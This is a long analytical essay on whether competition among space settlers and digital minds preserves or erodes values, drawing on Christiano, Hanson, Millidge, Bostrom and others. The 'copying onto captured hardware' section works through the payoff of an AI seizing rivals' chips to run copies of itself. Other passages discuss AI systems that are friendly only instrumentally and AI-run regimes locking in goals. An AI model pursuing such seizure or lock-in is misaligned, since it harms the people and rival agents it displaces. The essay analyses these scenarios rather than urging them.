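Christiano thinks history looks different because animals and most people act on drives that work over short distances and times. The creatures that spread have been those that directly wanted the things that lead to spreading. Parents also can't copy their values into their children, and a charity's founder has to hire staff with values of their own. Machine minds could remove both obstacles.

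Christiano's optimism comes mostly from a separate guess about what patient people want. He thinks humanity's long-term wishes are largely altruistic, though he admits he is judging mainly from academics and intellectuals. He thinks a world shaped by everyone's long-term wishes might be ten times worse by his standards than one shaped by his own wishes, but probably not a thousand times worse.

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepts that far-sighted altruists might survive competition but expects them to remain a minority. Companies and governments plan ahead too. He doesn't see how caring about events a million years away would help anyone displace rich people who plan shrewdly over shorter periods, since those people will also invest in advanced AI and profit from it. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as any altruist.

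The growth formula is a partial answer to Tomasik, because even a small difference in saving compounds over centuries if nobody taxes or seizes the gains. But it gives patient settlers no advantage over the long-lived egoist, who saves just as much. Tomasik also points out that values drift for social reasons even when selection is weak. His default guess is that the balance between selfish and altruistic forces will be roughly the same as it is among powerful people today.

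A commenter on Christiano's post raised the more immediate problem that the first machines able to hold their values steady may be less efficient than rivals that can't, and may be outcompeted before their patience helps them. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future is weak in the long run, unless it gains an irreversible advantage, for instance by killing everyone else. He thought people would probably get through the transition with their values intact, but put the chance below 90%. *Should we expect the future to be good* is more sceptical. It argues that even if people who share our values gain outsized influence, they may fail to make the future go well, because it depends on a vast number of interacting factors, many still unknown.

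### Two steps instead of 720 generations

Selection needs generations, and Hanson's frontier settlers would go through hundreds of them just to cross the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that settlers could skip nearly all of these. A probe coasting through empty space needs no fuel, so reaching a distant galaxy takes longer than reaching a near one but needs little more energy.

In their plan, robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to mine the planet, throw the material into orbit and turn half of it into solar collectors, which power more mining. Each round takes five years, and Mercury is gone after 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, then fire probes at every galaxy within reach. The probes carry rockets only to slow down.

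| Rocket for slowing down | Mass of each probe | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed for all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 0.5c | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 0.8c | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times allow for losses in collecting the sunlight and launching the probes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly estimates that less than a minute of the Sun's output would be enough to launch ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of light speed.

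The plan assumes a 30-gram replicator, which nobody knows how to build. With a 500-tonne one, roughly the size of a 1980 design, the launches would take up to 11,400 years' worth of sunlight. That is still short compared with flights that last billions of years. Dust is a bigger threat to the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 antimatter probes must set out for one to survive the longest trips, and they allow 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it from 31 to about 700 trillion. Settlers would then have to travel in shorter hops, which would give Hanson's kind of selection time to work.

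If the long flights succeed, each probe builds its own collectors on arrival and sends probes to nearly every star in its galaxy at once. At the extreme, only two steps separate the home system from all its colonies. If each step carried a 1% risk that a colony's goals change, 98% of colonies would still have the original goals after two steps, compared with fewer than 0.1% after 720 steps.

This makes the launch extremely important, because whoever programs the probes could permanently decide what billions of galaxies are used for. A mistake in the program would be as well protected against change as the rest of it. Armstrong and Sandberg also describe a ruling group that has no use for distant galaxies but fills them with "police probes" so that nobody can escape its control.

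### How much to burn for speed

In *Space races*, Sandberg works out the trade-off for settlers who can turn matter entirely into energy. If they make a fraction f of their matter into probes and burn the rest to launch them, the energy balance gives γ = 1/f, and the speed is

v = c√(1 − f²)

Burning half of the matter gives a speed of 0.87c, burning 90% gives 0.995c and burning 99% gives 0.99995c. Going from 90% to 99% leaves a tenth as many probes and makes each one only half a percent faster. But over 10 billion light-years they would arrive about 50 million years earlier, so anyone in a race could be tempted to burn the extra matter.

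Burning more matter doesn't help once probes reach the highest speed that dust and gas allow. In Sandberg's simplest model, settlers who want to reach everything in a large region as early as possible do best by burning about 73% of their matter. The probes with the furthest to go travel at close to light speed and the others go more slowly, so that they all arrive together. If every probe flew at 0.96c instead, the settlers would still burn about 73%, and the matter in one solar system would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of the 10^22 stars in the reachable universe.

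Sandberg also concludes that if two groups can see each other's plans, the richer one can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster and take everything, at least until both reach the speed limit. Shulman's argument shows that good values need not slow settlers down, but Eudaimonians who start out poorer than the Locusts could still lose this way.

### Whether settlers could hold a star

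Settling a star first is worth little if someone else can take it afterwards. Sandberg assumes that nobody can, because owners about to lose a star could burn its resources and leave the invader with nothing. Locusts could easily make that threat, but eudaimonians would be threatening to destroy the lives they had waited so long to create, so an invader might not believe them unless they had built machines to carry it out automatically. The threat also wouldn't deter an attacker who only wanted to eliminate a rival.

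Distance gives defenders a better kind of protection. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* (2026) considers a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart, and finds three weapons that known physics allows:

- **Lasers** arrive without warning. A beam of 10^35 watts could blow the Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second. But the attackers would be aiming at where a target was seen 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive.
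- **Fast projectiles** can steer towards a moving target. At 0.9c, though, they would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from their launch, and defenders only have to push them off course. A sideways push of one metre per second, given a light-year out, makes such a projectile miss by 35,000 km unless it can correct its path.
- **Invasion fleets** have to slow down, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years. They would then face an enemy with all its industry close by.

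Defenders would do best to leave planets and stars, whose positions are easy to predict, and live in billions of scattered habitats that change course at random. A habitat that changed its speed by 100 metres a second could be more than a light-year and a half from where the attackers expected it after five million years. The protection is much weaker between neighbouring stars. If the attackers' information is only eight years out of date, the same change puts the habitat about 25 million km from its expected position, less than a fifth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

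Scattering has drawbacks, since habitats far from any star can't run on starlight and minds spread over large distances think slowly. A young colony would also be an easy target while it was still building collectors around its star.

The writer Gwern argues in *Colder Wars* that attackers have the advantage. An attack in space can come from any direction, do enormous damage and give almost no warning. Blowing up an incoming asteroid doesn't help much, because the pieces keep moving at the same speed. Accelerating a comet the size of Halley's to half the speed of light would take about two and a half hours of the Sun's output, by the kinetic energy formula. Anyone who could launch probes at every galaxy could easily supply that much energy.

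Gwern also doubts that the threat of retaliation would work, because the victim would not know whom to punish. Investigators can trace the material in a nuclear bomb to the country that made it, even after it explodes. But an attacker could secretly enter a rival's solar system and aim one of the comets already there at the rival, or use a comet stolen from a third party.

These arguments are strongest against people who live on planets. A comet that destroys a planet doesn't harm a habitat on the other side of the star. *Colder Wars* also concedes that it isn't clear whether a planet's lasers would beat an asteroid armed with lasers of its own. But the asteroid's crew only have to hold out until impact.

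Attackers would also need a reason to attack. According to Nautilus, Janne Korhonen, a researcher at Aalto University in Finland, thinks even aliens with far better technology would be very unlikely to attack us. Most wars are about resources, and neighbours who saw an attack might join in against the attacker. The risk of neighbours joining in gives some protection even where defence is weak, but only if they can tell who attacked first.

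### Torres and the case for staying home

The philosopher Phil Torres predicts that space settlements would fight each other. A 2018 article by Torres argues that people who spread through space would evolve into many species with different cultures, religions and politics. Without a common ruler, they would live in the constant fear of one another that Thomas Hobbes described. The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes the conclusion that people should put off settlement, and "the longer the delay, the better". *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (Torres, 2018) also rejects the idea of colonies as insurance, and argues that they could make the annihilation of humanity more likely.

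In his reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković argues that aggression and territorial behaviour come from biological evolution and that posthumans would leave them behind. This is the weakest part of his case, because fear doesn't require inherited aggression. Two calm and reasonable governments may still race for the solar system if each is moderately suspicious of the other.

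Ćirković is more convincing about plunder. He thinks defenders would have an orders-of-magnitude advantage in information, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces. Defenders could also destroy whatever the attackers had come for. And attackers would have easier options, because even if settlers had claimed 99% of the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars, 2.5 billion would still be free.

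He also dismisses the galaxy-destroying weapon that Torres mentions. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as is released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. He complains that Torres treats a colony on Mars, a few minutes away by radio, as if it were a civilisation in another galaxy.

Ćirković adds that posthumans would become just as diverse if they stayed on Earth, where they could reach one another much more easily. A ban on settlement would therefore prevent the conflicts Torres fears only if someone also suppressed diversity on Earth, and he finds such suppression repugnant. He also expects that if humans stayed home, some other species would take the resources. His point about diversity is a good answer to anyone who thinks staying on Earth would be safe, but a single planet can at least have a common government, which nobody could enforce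 across thousands of light-years.

### If defence is weak

The argument from free stars stops working once there is nothing left to claim. Eudaimonians then stop racing and start spending, just when Locusts can grow only by taking what others have.

Suppose the Locusts and the Eudaimonians each hold 100 equally rich star systems, and the Locusts put everything into attack. If defence takes a tenth of the resources that attack does, and the Locusts attack every system equally, the Eudaimonians use 10% of their resources on defence and keep 90% for better things. But the Locusts might send everything against one system, and help from the others might arrive years too late, so every system would have to be able to hold off the forces of all 100 Locust systems. Even if defence took only a hundredth of the resources of attack, the Eudaimonians would have to use everything they had. To keep 90%,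 they would need defence to take only a thousandth. However, the Locusts would leave their own systems exposed, so a threat to strike back could make such an attack less likely.

The expansion of the universe will eventually end part of the danger. As the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out, it will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Sandberg expects this in about 100 billion years. After that, settlers would be safe from everyone outside their own group of galaxies, but not from their neighbours within it. Sandberg also warns that settlers lose the ability to enforce agreements as they spread out, so they would have to establish good rules before they lose contact.

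Weak defence would do the most harm to the most patient settlers, because anyone saving resources until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy would have to guard them for an extremely long time. Shulman accepted that the need for defence might spoil such plans but pointed out that settlers could use their resources quickly instead. They might then lose most of the gains from waiting but still create an enormous number of good lives.

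### Suffering along the way

A critic of Shulman's argument worried that the probes might suffer. Most would fail, and if running out of energy felt like starving, an expansion meant to create happiness might cause more misery than it was worth. Shulman answered that a probe is mostly engine, fuel and shielding, with little room for computing, and the critic conceded that he had probably been too pessimistic.

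Some arithmetic supports Shulman. Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter plan uses about 165 billion probes. Suppose each ran a human-like mind that was miserable for 10 billion years. If a human-like mind needs 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, the collectors around a single star could run enough of them to live through the same total number of years in a little over two hours.

The colonies' actions after arrival therefore matter far more than how the probes feel on the way. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* argues that settlement would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in control, for example by spreading wild animals to other worlds. Eudaimonians who filled a galaxy with beautiful wildernesses might cause far more pain than all their probes would feel, while keeping their original values.

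## Whether competition itself produces values worth having

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep their values by putting off happy lives until the race for resources is over. But people want happy lives because of how their ancestors evolved. Those ancestors competed for food, mates and territory for hundreds of millions of years, and this competition produced a species that cares about friendship and fairness. On this view, it is a mistake to worry that competition will erode our values, because competition created them.

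The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a recent version of the argument in a talk in San Diego in December 2025 (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*). The talk concerns a future in which perhaps trillions of AI systems compete and none can dominate the rest. Alexander had feared that rivals in such a world would give up everything except what helps them compete. Millidge replies that if harsh competition could produce creatures like us, something in Alexander's model must be wrong.

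### Why one type doesn't take over

Competition can leave many designs rather than a single best one. The ocean contains a great many kinds of plankton, even though the water is much the same for thousands of miles and they compete for the same sunlight with almost nothing to spare. Millidge gives several reasons for this variety. An organism has limited energy, so whatever it uses for armour it can't use for growth. Each further increase in any one ability brings less benefit. And each new species creates openings for others, such as those that eat it.

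The most important reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one species spreads, its predators, parasites and rivals gain more by specialising against it. Suppose a type grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest while it is rare, but loses a point of that advantage for every 20% of the population it makes up. If p is its share, its advantage in percentage points is

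2 − 5p

The advantage disappears when the type reaches 40% of the population, and above that it grows more slowly than the others. Millidge compares this to coalition politics, where everyone else joins forces against whoever is winning. With a constant advantage of 2 points, the type would have gone from 1% to 99% of the population in about 460 years.

This is a good reason to doubt that competition will make all minds identical, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will remove leisure or love, because frequency-dependent selection protects a trait only if the trait does better when it is rare. If taking time off costs a digital worker a tenth of its earnings no matter how many others do the same, leisure gains no advantage from being rare. Competition could then produce many kinds of digital mind that all work around the clock.

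### How cooperation could produce kindness

Millidge's case for kindness starts with the advantage of cooperation. Ten people who share food and defend each other will usually defeat ten loners, but only if they can deal with members who take without giving. He thinks many human feelings evolved to sustain this cooperation. Affection keeps allies together, and anger makes people punish cheats. Even envy is useful, because it makes people resist anyone becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest of the group. Other mammals have versions of these feelings too.

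Ideas such as justice, duty and charity came later, as societies looked for ways to teach cooperation to people who weren't born with it. Millidge puts liberalism in the same category. It let people who disagreed about religion trade and live together, and he thinks this helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the 18th and 19th centuries.

The cultural half of this account has some support. The New Atlantis' *On the Origin of Cooperation* argues that theories based only on genes, such as the theory that animals help relatives who share their genes, can't explain the largest forms of human cooperation, and that social learning must be part of the explanation. This is encouraging for AI because language models learn from human culture, and Millidge points out that they already understand its values very well. But a model can understand a value without holding it, and values learned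 from culture may be easier to change than instincts.

### The conditions and how digital minds might break them

Millidge lists conditions that must hold for competition to produce values worth having, and doubts that digital minds would meet all of them.

| Condition | What it does | How digital minds might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Lets the others unite against a bully | One system becomes stronger than all the rest together |
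| Gains from trade | Makes partners worth having | Each system pursues a single goal and has little to offer the others |
| Memory and reputation | Costs a cheat its future partners | Merging and splitting leave no stable individual to hold responsible |
| A need to deter cheating | Gives honesty and anger a purpose | Systems read each other's thoughts, so cheating becomes impossible |
| Good communication | Makes bargains possible | Probably not broken, since AI systems could exchange thoughts directly |
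| Limited computing power | Makes simple moral rules useful | Systems calculate the best move every time |

Reputation makes honesty advantageous when the same parties keep dealing with each other, as with the two states that could punish each other for cutting welfare. Digital minds with long lives and perfect memories would easily meet this condition.

Unlimited calculation is a bigger problem. A person who believes that stealing is wrong mostly doesn't steal, even when nobody is watching. Millidge regards such rules as shortcuts that save people from working out the consequences each time. A mind that could easily work out the consequences would steal in exactly the cases where it would gain from stealing. It might cooperate nearly all the time and still have no values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

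Merging could remove the relationships that friendship and fairness regulate, because two minds that combine their goals no longer have to trust each other. A digital mind could also send copies of itself where a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might want his throne. Millidge finds the prospect of merging exciting and compares it to the point in evolution when single cells joined to form animals. He thinks a merged mind would need values that appeal to everyone it wants to absorb, as liberalism did. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the talk pointed out that a merged mind could instead offer each newcomer a share in its goals. For example, a mind that wants paperclips could absorb one that wants staples by caring 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both might gain.

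### Copying onto captured hardware

In the most forceful reply in that discussion, a commenter argued that Millidge had shown only that kindness is better than some alternatives. To survive strong competition, kindness has to be the best strategy available, and it may not be for a mind that can copy itself. Such a mind can seize computer chips, run copies of itself on them and use the copies to seize more chips, which the commenter called "zombie dynamics".

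Suppose two agents each produce 10 units a day alone and 13 when they trade. If one destroys the other but can't copy itself, it loses its trading partner and gains hardware with no one to run on it. If it can install a copy that does the partner's job, it gets the output of both, or 26 units a day. If the attack used up 100 units, the extra 13 units a day would replace them in eight days.

Patience doesn't discourage an attack here, because the longer an agent expects to exist, the more the captured hardware is worth to it. A boycott by other agents would also do little, since the attacker's copies can trade with each other. To deter the attack, the other agents would have to be strong enough to defeat the attacker and willing to try. So of all Millidge's conditions, roughly equal power probably matters most once minds can copy themselves.

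The same commenter distinguished caring about a friend from finding friendship useful. A child who learns to ask her parents for lifts because it is useful stops asking once she can drive. An AI system that is friendly only because it has learned that friendliness is useful could turn on its allies just as easily when circumstances change. Human affection is more durable because evolution made it innate, and people keep caring about friends who can no longer help them. Another commenter thought evolution could have met the same need in many other ways, producing social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

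Someone who appears to be Millidge accepts much of this in a response, writing that competition can produce goodness and once did, but not systematically, and that future cooperation might not involve humans or resemble what we think of as good. This supports the claim that competition could produce goodness again, but not a prediction that it will. The human example is also open to Bostrom's objection that only evolution's successes are around to look back on it.

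### Which minds would compete

The outcome also depends on which minds enter the competition. A LessWrong writer argued in 2026 that ruthless agents would probably win a competition for survival among highly intelligent agents picked at random from all possible designs. But AI systems aren't picked at random. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and smaller developers tend to imitate or copy the leaders' models. The first AI system far more capable than people will therefore probably descend from something like Claude or ChatGPT, and any goals it has will come from its training.

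This makes the starting point much less random than it might have been, but not necessarily good, because training can produce goals that nobody intended. The writer also thought people could still create the ruthless contest, for instance by giving money to AI agents that keep learning and releasing them on the internet.

The starting point might matter less later on if competition keeps shaping values indefinitely, and an older essay puts the chance of that at more than 30%. Christiano had argued that patient agents can compete now and pursue their values later. The essay objects that these agents must also make sure their successors share their values, while agents that don't mind what their successors want can save that effort. It adds that the most powerful countries today are not those that work hardest to control what their citizens think.

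Suppose a careful line of AI systems uses 1% of its resources to check each new generation, while a careless line does no checking. The careful line is about 5% smaller than its rival after five redesigns, half the size after 70, and less than a thousandth of the size after 700. A commenter on the essay expected only a handful of redesigns, after which checking would take almost no resources. The essay's writer replied that each new kind of mind might bring a new problem, so checking might always take resources.

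If the essay is right, competition threatens the goals of fanatics as well as those of careful altruists. An AI system that wants only paperclips must also worry about whether its successors will want them. By the essay's guess, a future left to such competition would be about 10% as good as one under human control, which is poor but far better than a universe of paperclips. Early choices would also probably leave traces, according to the essay, just as animals still have features that their ancestors evolved hundreds of millions of years ago, despite competing ever since.

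### Hanson's descendants

Hanson has long expected evolution to change what our descendants want. In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson (1997) asked whether they would want what we want. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicts that with enough further evolution they will simply want more descendants, and know it. People today have various desires that mostly used to lead to children. A taste for sugar, for example, helped when food was scarce but does harm when it is plentiful. A mind that wanted descendants directly could work out what to eat in either case, so it should do better in a changing world.

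Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing predictions he knows. He doesn't think a strong world government would necessarily prevent it, because if officials decided who could reproduce, selection would favour whoever was best at winning them over. The only way he sees to prevent it is to stop evolution altogether, which he thinks would risk a slow decay and isn't worth it.

Hanson later softened the prediction in *More On Evolved Values*. Minds also have to present themselves to others, and he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary. The values it announces show which allies it supports, so different minds would announce different values and hold some things sacred, much as people do. Future minds would then be more like us in the values they profess, though not necessarily in what they do. He adds that the gap between the two would have to be small if others could watch their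 decisions closely.

Hanson also denies that AI systems would be strangers to us. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that culture now passes on more of what shapes human behaviour than DNA does. Developers are training AI systems to express love, laughter, friendship and respect for law, and those systems will tend to pass these traits on to later ones. He concludes that fighting them would be an evolutionary mistake, like keeping everyone on Earth for fear that people in space would outnumber those who stayed. But an evolutionary mistake can still be a good choice for the person who makes it. Many people have good reasons to use contraception, even though it leaves them with fewer descendants.

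### The danger of too little selection

In recent years Hanson has worried more about weak selection than strong selection. *Our Big Oops*, a post from February 2025, says that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single global elite culture. Because of wealth and peace, cultures now rarely die, and activists change them quickly, mostly without regard to whether the changes help the cultures survive. Hanson calls this cultural drift.

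If one culture in a hundred failed each century, 200,000 peasant cultures would provide 2,000 failures to learn from, and 200 national cultures would provide two. A single world culture would provide none until it failed. Hanson thinks ours might fail and be replaced by groups with many children, such as the Amish. In one of several blog posts on the subject from autumn 2026, he warns that civilisations may go on rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to adapt that don't depend on mass death.

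He proposes more competition as the cure. *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* argues that the strongest selection has usually come from activities people consider close to evil: secret politicking among foragers, war among farmers, and capitalism since then. He would like capitalism to run most things, for example through for-profit governments or investors who pay parents to raise productive children. He also hopes that AI systems, which companies build and own, could make the transition less painful.

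Hanson is less sentimental about morality than Millidge. He thinks foragers got smarter mostly by pretending to serve the group while they plotted with allies. A reader asked why psychopaths are so rare if that is true. Frequency-dependent selection may be the answer, since a cheat does best when nearly everyone else is trusting. If so, competition could preserve a few cheats indefinitely, along with the variety that Millidge welcomes.

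The weakest step in the drift argument is the claim that selection on cultures has nearly stopped. Selection can remove ideas without removing the people who hold them, as when a country abandons a policy after seeing it fail in a neighboring country. Hanson also judges a culture by whether it lasts, but a culture can last without being good to live in. Millidge shares his distrust of slack, meaning spare resources that let people do things that don't help them compete, because he thinks most changes that happen without selection are bad. Yet people in rich countries have become less violent and more opposed to racism while they had more slack than ever.

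### Cooperation, consciousness and our own values

The debate conflates three questions: whether the survivors of competition would cooperate, whether they would be conscious and live well, and whether we have reason to prefer our present values to theirs. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others.

Millidge's argument is strongest on cooperation. There is a good case that cooperation would survive among many agents of similar power, but it might not include humans. Humans cooperate with one another on a vast scale but keep weaker animals in factory farms. Millidge suggests that people could take part by connecting their brains to computers, though it isn't clear what they would contribute. One of his critics gave the example of corporations, which keep agreements and guard their reputations. The critic was glad that they do, but thought a world containing only corporations would be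 dead.

In a debate with Hanson, which Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the AI researcher Katja Grace said she wouldn't value a world in which processes without experience merely made a number go up. Hanson suggested that customers would pay at least 5% more for assistants with real experiences, and that the easiest way to make a machine seem conscious may be to make it conscious. Grace thought people might prefer assistants without experiences. Even if Hanson is right about customers, they would be paying for something they can't check, and he himself says that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness. In an economy where machines buy from machines, there might be no customers willing to pay extra for real experiences.

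*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* argues more generally for optimism, on the grounds that joy is probably common among possible minds. If so, Bostrom's world without consciousness is less likely, but that doesn't make a world of conscious minds with joyless lives any less likely. Evolution gave animals hunger and pain as well as affection, and it didn't tend to make good experiences outweigh bad ones.

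That leaves the question of whose values should count. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson asks how much change a music lover would accept. She might not mind if one song disappeared as long as people still liked hip hop, or if hip hop disappeared as long as people still liked music. He then asks whether she would mind if music gave way to something else that was difficult, expressive and enjoyable. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in a separate debate with Hanson, said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, but he didn't extend this tolerance to AI.

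Knowing where our values came from doesn't settle whether they are worth having. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, Mogensen (2014) examines whether evolutionary explanations undermine moral beliefs, given that natural selection has not favoured true ones. If such explanations do undermine them, the values of whoever wins the next round of competition are no more trustworthy than ours. If not, we can go on judging the winners by our own standards, as Millidge does when he offers kindness as evidence that competition turned out well.

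Carlsmith's essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* discusses Hanson's charge that people fear AI systems out of loyalty to their own kind. Carlsmith reads Hanson as denying that AI systems are more likely than future humans to kill people, break laws, or have values that would make the future worthless. Carlsmith then supposes that Hanson is right about the facts, and that even without AI, human values would eventually drift so far that our descendants' world would be worthless to us. In that case, anyone who objects to a universe of paperclips because of what it would lack should object just as strongly when the paperclip makers are human.

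## What could stop the competition, and how likely that is

Assadi considers three ways to restrain competition, any of which would let people choose the future rather than accept whatever competition produces. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Many powers could agree to give those practices up. Or technology could make territory so easy to defend that each society could ignore its rivals. People would also need to know where their choices would lead, and Assadi leaves open whether they ever could.

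### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

Once pay has fallen to the $2 an hour that a copy costs to run, a digital mind that takes a tenth of its time off falls $4.80 a day short of covering its running cost. Bostrom considers two ways to keep minds that take time off from disappearing.

One way to stop the competition is to prevent more ruthless competitors from ever existing. Copying digital minds carefully would prevent random changes, but minds also change as they learn, and some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure. A government would have to get rid of those people and then forbid experiments and social change. Bostrom thinks a society that couldn't change would be undesirable in itself.

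The other option is for a government to tax minds that work around the clock and give the money to minds that take time off. If there were equal numbers of each, a tax of about $2.53 a day on each mind that works nonstop would let both kinds break even, with pay at about $2.11 an hour instead of $2. Bostrom prefers this to a ban because society can still use the nonstop workers where they are most productive.

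But the tax has the same weakness as a limit on copying, since a neighbouring country without it could sell the same work for about 5% less. Selection would then act on countries instead of individual minds. A government that expected this might drop the tax before it fell behind. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside rivals, could keep such a policy permanently.

He doesn't expect people to solve the problem by spending their own money on the kinds of minds they value. Their descendants might lose interest, and stronger minds might rob them or lobby for unfair laws. People would also leave the cost to each other. Even if a million people were each willing to give $100 to preserve such minds, each could keep the money and rely on the other 999,999 to give.

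Bostrom's singleton could be a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce on one another, and it might only uphold a few basic laws. His claim that only a singleton would work is therefore compatible with much of what Assadi calls strong coordination. They disagree more about defence, since Bostrom doubts that minds could hold off fitter rivals forever while putting resources into things that don't help them compete.

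### Routes to a world government

The political scientist Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that the world will end up with a single state that has a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. In his account, individuals and groups struggle for recognition from others, while rivalry between states makes war more and more destructive. Together, these forces push the world through five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state. Each stage is unstable in a way that leads to the next. Wendt guessed that a world state would arrive within 100 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

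Wendt compares the formation of a world state to the growth of an embryo, which becomes an adult unless disease or death interrupts it. A nuclear war or a permanent stalemate might interrupt the formation of a world state. Nuclear weapons have made war between great powers potentially ruinous for about eighty years, and those powers have relied on deterrence instead of merging. Wendt allows for long delays, so this doesn't refute him. But if a world state took thousands of years to form, competition could already have changed what its citizens wanted.

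Assadi is more cautious about the trend. Human societies have grown from bands to cities, empires and superpowers, but no state has ever ruled everyone.

If a world government formed by consent, it might grow out of existing institutions. Officials in very different countries already adopt similar rules on matters such as human cloning, and Hanson has suggested that national elites are merging into a global one that could eventually govern. Current institutions are far from this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it believes are building a bomb, so it has little influence over a country that doesn't want the help. A new religion or ideology might do more to unite the world. In the year 600, someone asking who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered the Persian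 and Byzantine empires, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

The other way competition could end is by conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. That would need a much larger acceleration than Britain's. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, which would take a country from 15% to only 76%. To reach 95%, it would have to outgrow the rest 108-fold. In Hanson's growth model, an economy with machine workers grows 45% a year and one without them 4.3%. At those rates, going from 15% to 95% would take about 14 years. If one coalition grew 3% a year while everyone else stagnated, the same rise would take about 160 years. If several countries took off together, the balance between them might hardly change.

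Wealth alone wouldn't be enough either. Assadi puts North Korea's economy at about a twentieth the size of the South's, and the Bank of Korea's estimates put it closer to a sixtieth, yet nuclear weapons and artillery aimed at Seoul give the North far more influence than the size of its economy would suggest. On the other hand, a country that learned to block nuclear missiles while its rivals could not might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than them.

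### AI systems that keep a government's goals fixed

A world government would also have to last. Even a million years of rule would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life. Governments usually change direction because their leaders die and the successors disagree with them. Much longer lives for leaders might help prevent this, but AI could help more.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. Its founders would first build AI systems that understood what they wanted, then store copies in many places, with error correction to prevent the data from decaying. Other copies would do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so the institution would not depend on people who might change their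 minds. If the working copies drifted, a stored original could inspect and reset them.

Developers would have to give the first systems the intended goals, which nobody can yet do reliably. A copy restored after a million years would also have to learn a lot about the world before it could apply the founders' wishes, and that learning could start the drift again.

Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future as long as some group of humans, even a very small one, chose the AI systems' goals.

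### Tyranny and decay

Caplan wrote a chapter on the political danger for a book on global catastrophic risks. In an Econlib post about the chapter (2005), he says the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones didn't last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. AI officials that never died would remove this chance for a regime to change after its leader's death.

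A world tyranny would also be safer from outside influence. Caplan notes that its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. They could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes threaten them. In his chapter, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. He thinks exaggerated fears of other disasters might persuade countries to unite.

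The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that nobody could escape a world government's bad policies by moving abroad. Bostrom himself warns that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the risk of such a regime less urgent than some other problems because it requires several unlikely steps. The regime would have to gain control of a large part of the world and then entrench itself. But a world government set up to restrain competition would already have that control, so tyrants would only need to capture it.

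In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson raises a different worry, that global institutions might decay as many other complex systems do. Programmers add features to software until its parts depend on one another so much that every change is difficult, and eventually someone replaces the whole system. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way, though the emperor Justinian simplified Rome's. Older firms grow more slowly, industries with very few firms innovate less, and empires rise and fall. Biospheres and competitive industries keep improving even though most of their members decay, because new members replace the old ones, but a world government would have nothing to replace it.

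Caplan expects stagnation to make a world tyranny more stable, while Hanson's examples suggest that such a government would eventually collapse. But many of his examples are systems that lose out to newer rivals, and a badly run world government with no rivals might survive for a very long time. If it did collapse, competition would start again. Hanson suggests that keeping such institutions simple and modular might slow the decay, which would also suit Bostrom's idea of a singleton that enforces only a few laws.

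### Why rivals fail to agree

Rivals could restrain competition without a common ruler if they could make agreements that held. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fail to reach such agreements when war harms both sides. Suppose two equally strong states dispute territory worth 100 points, and a war would do 10 points of damage to each. Each expects to get 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Fearon found two main obstacles to such a deal.

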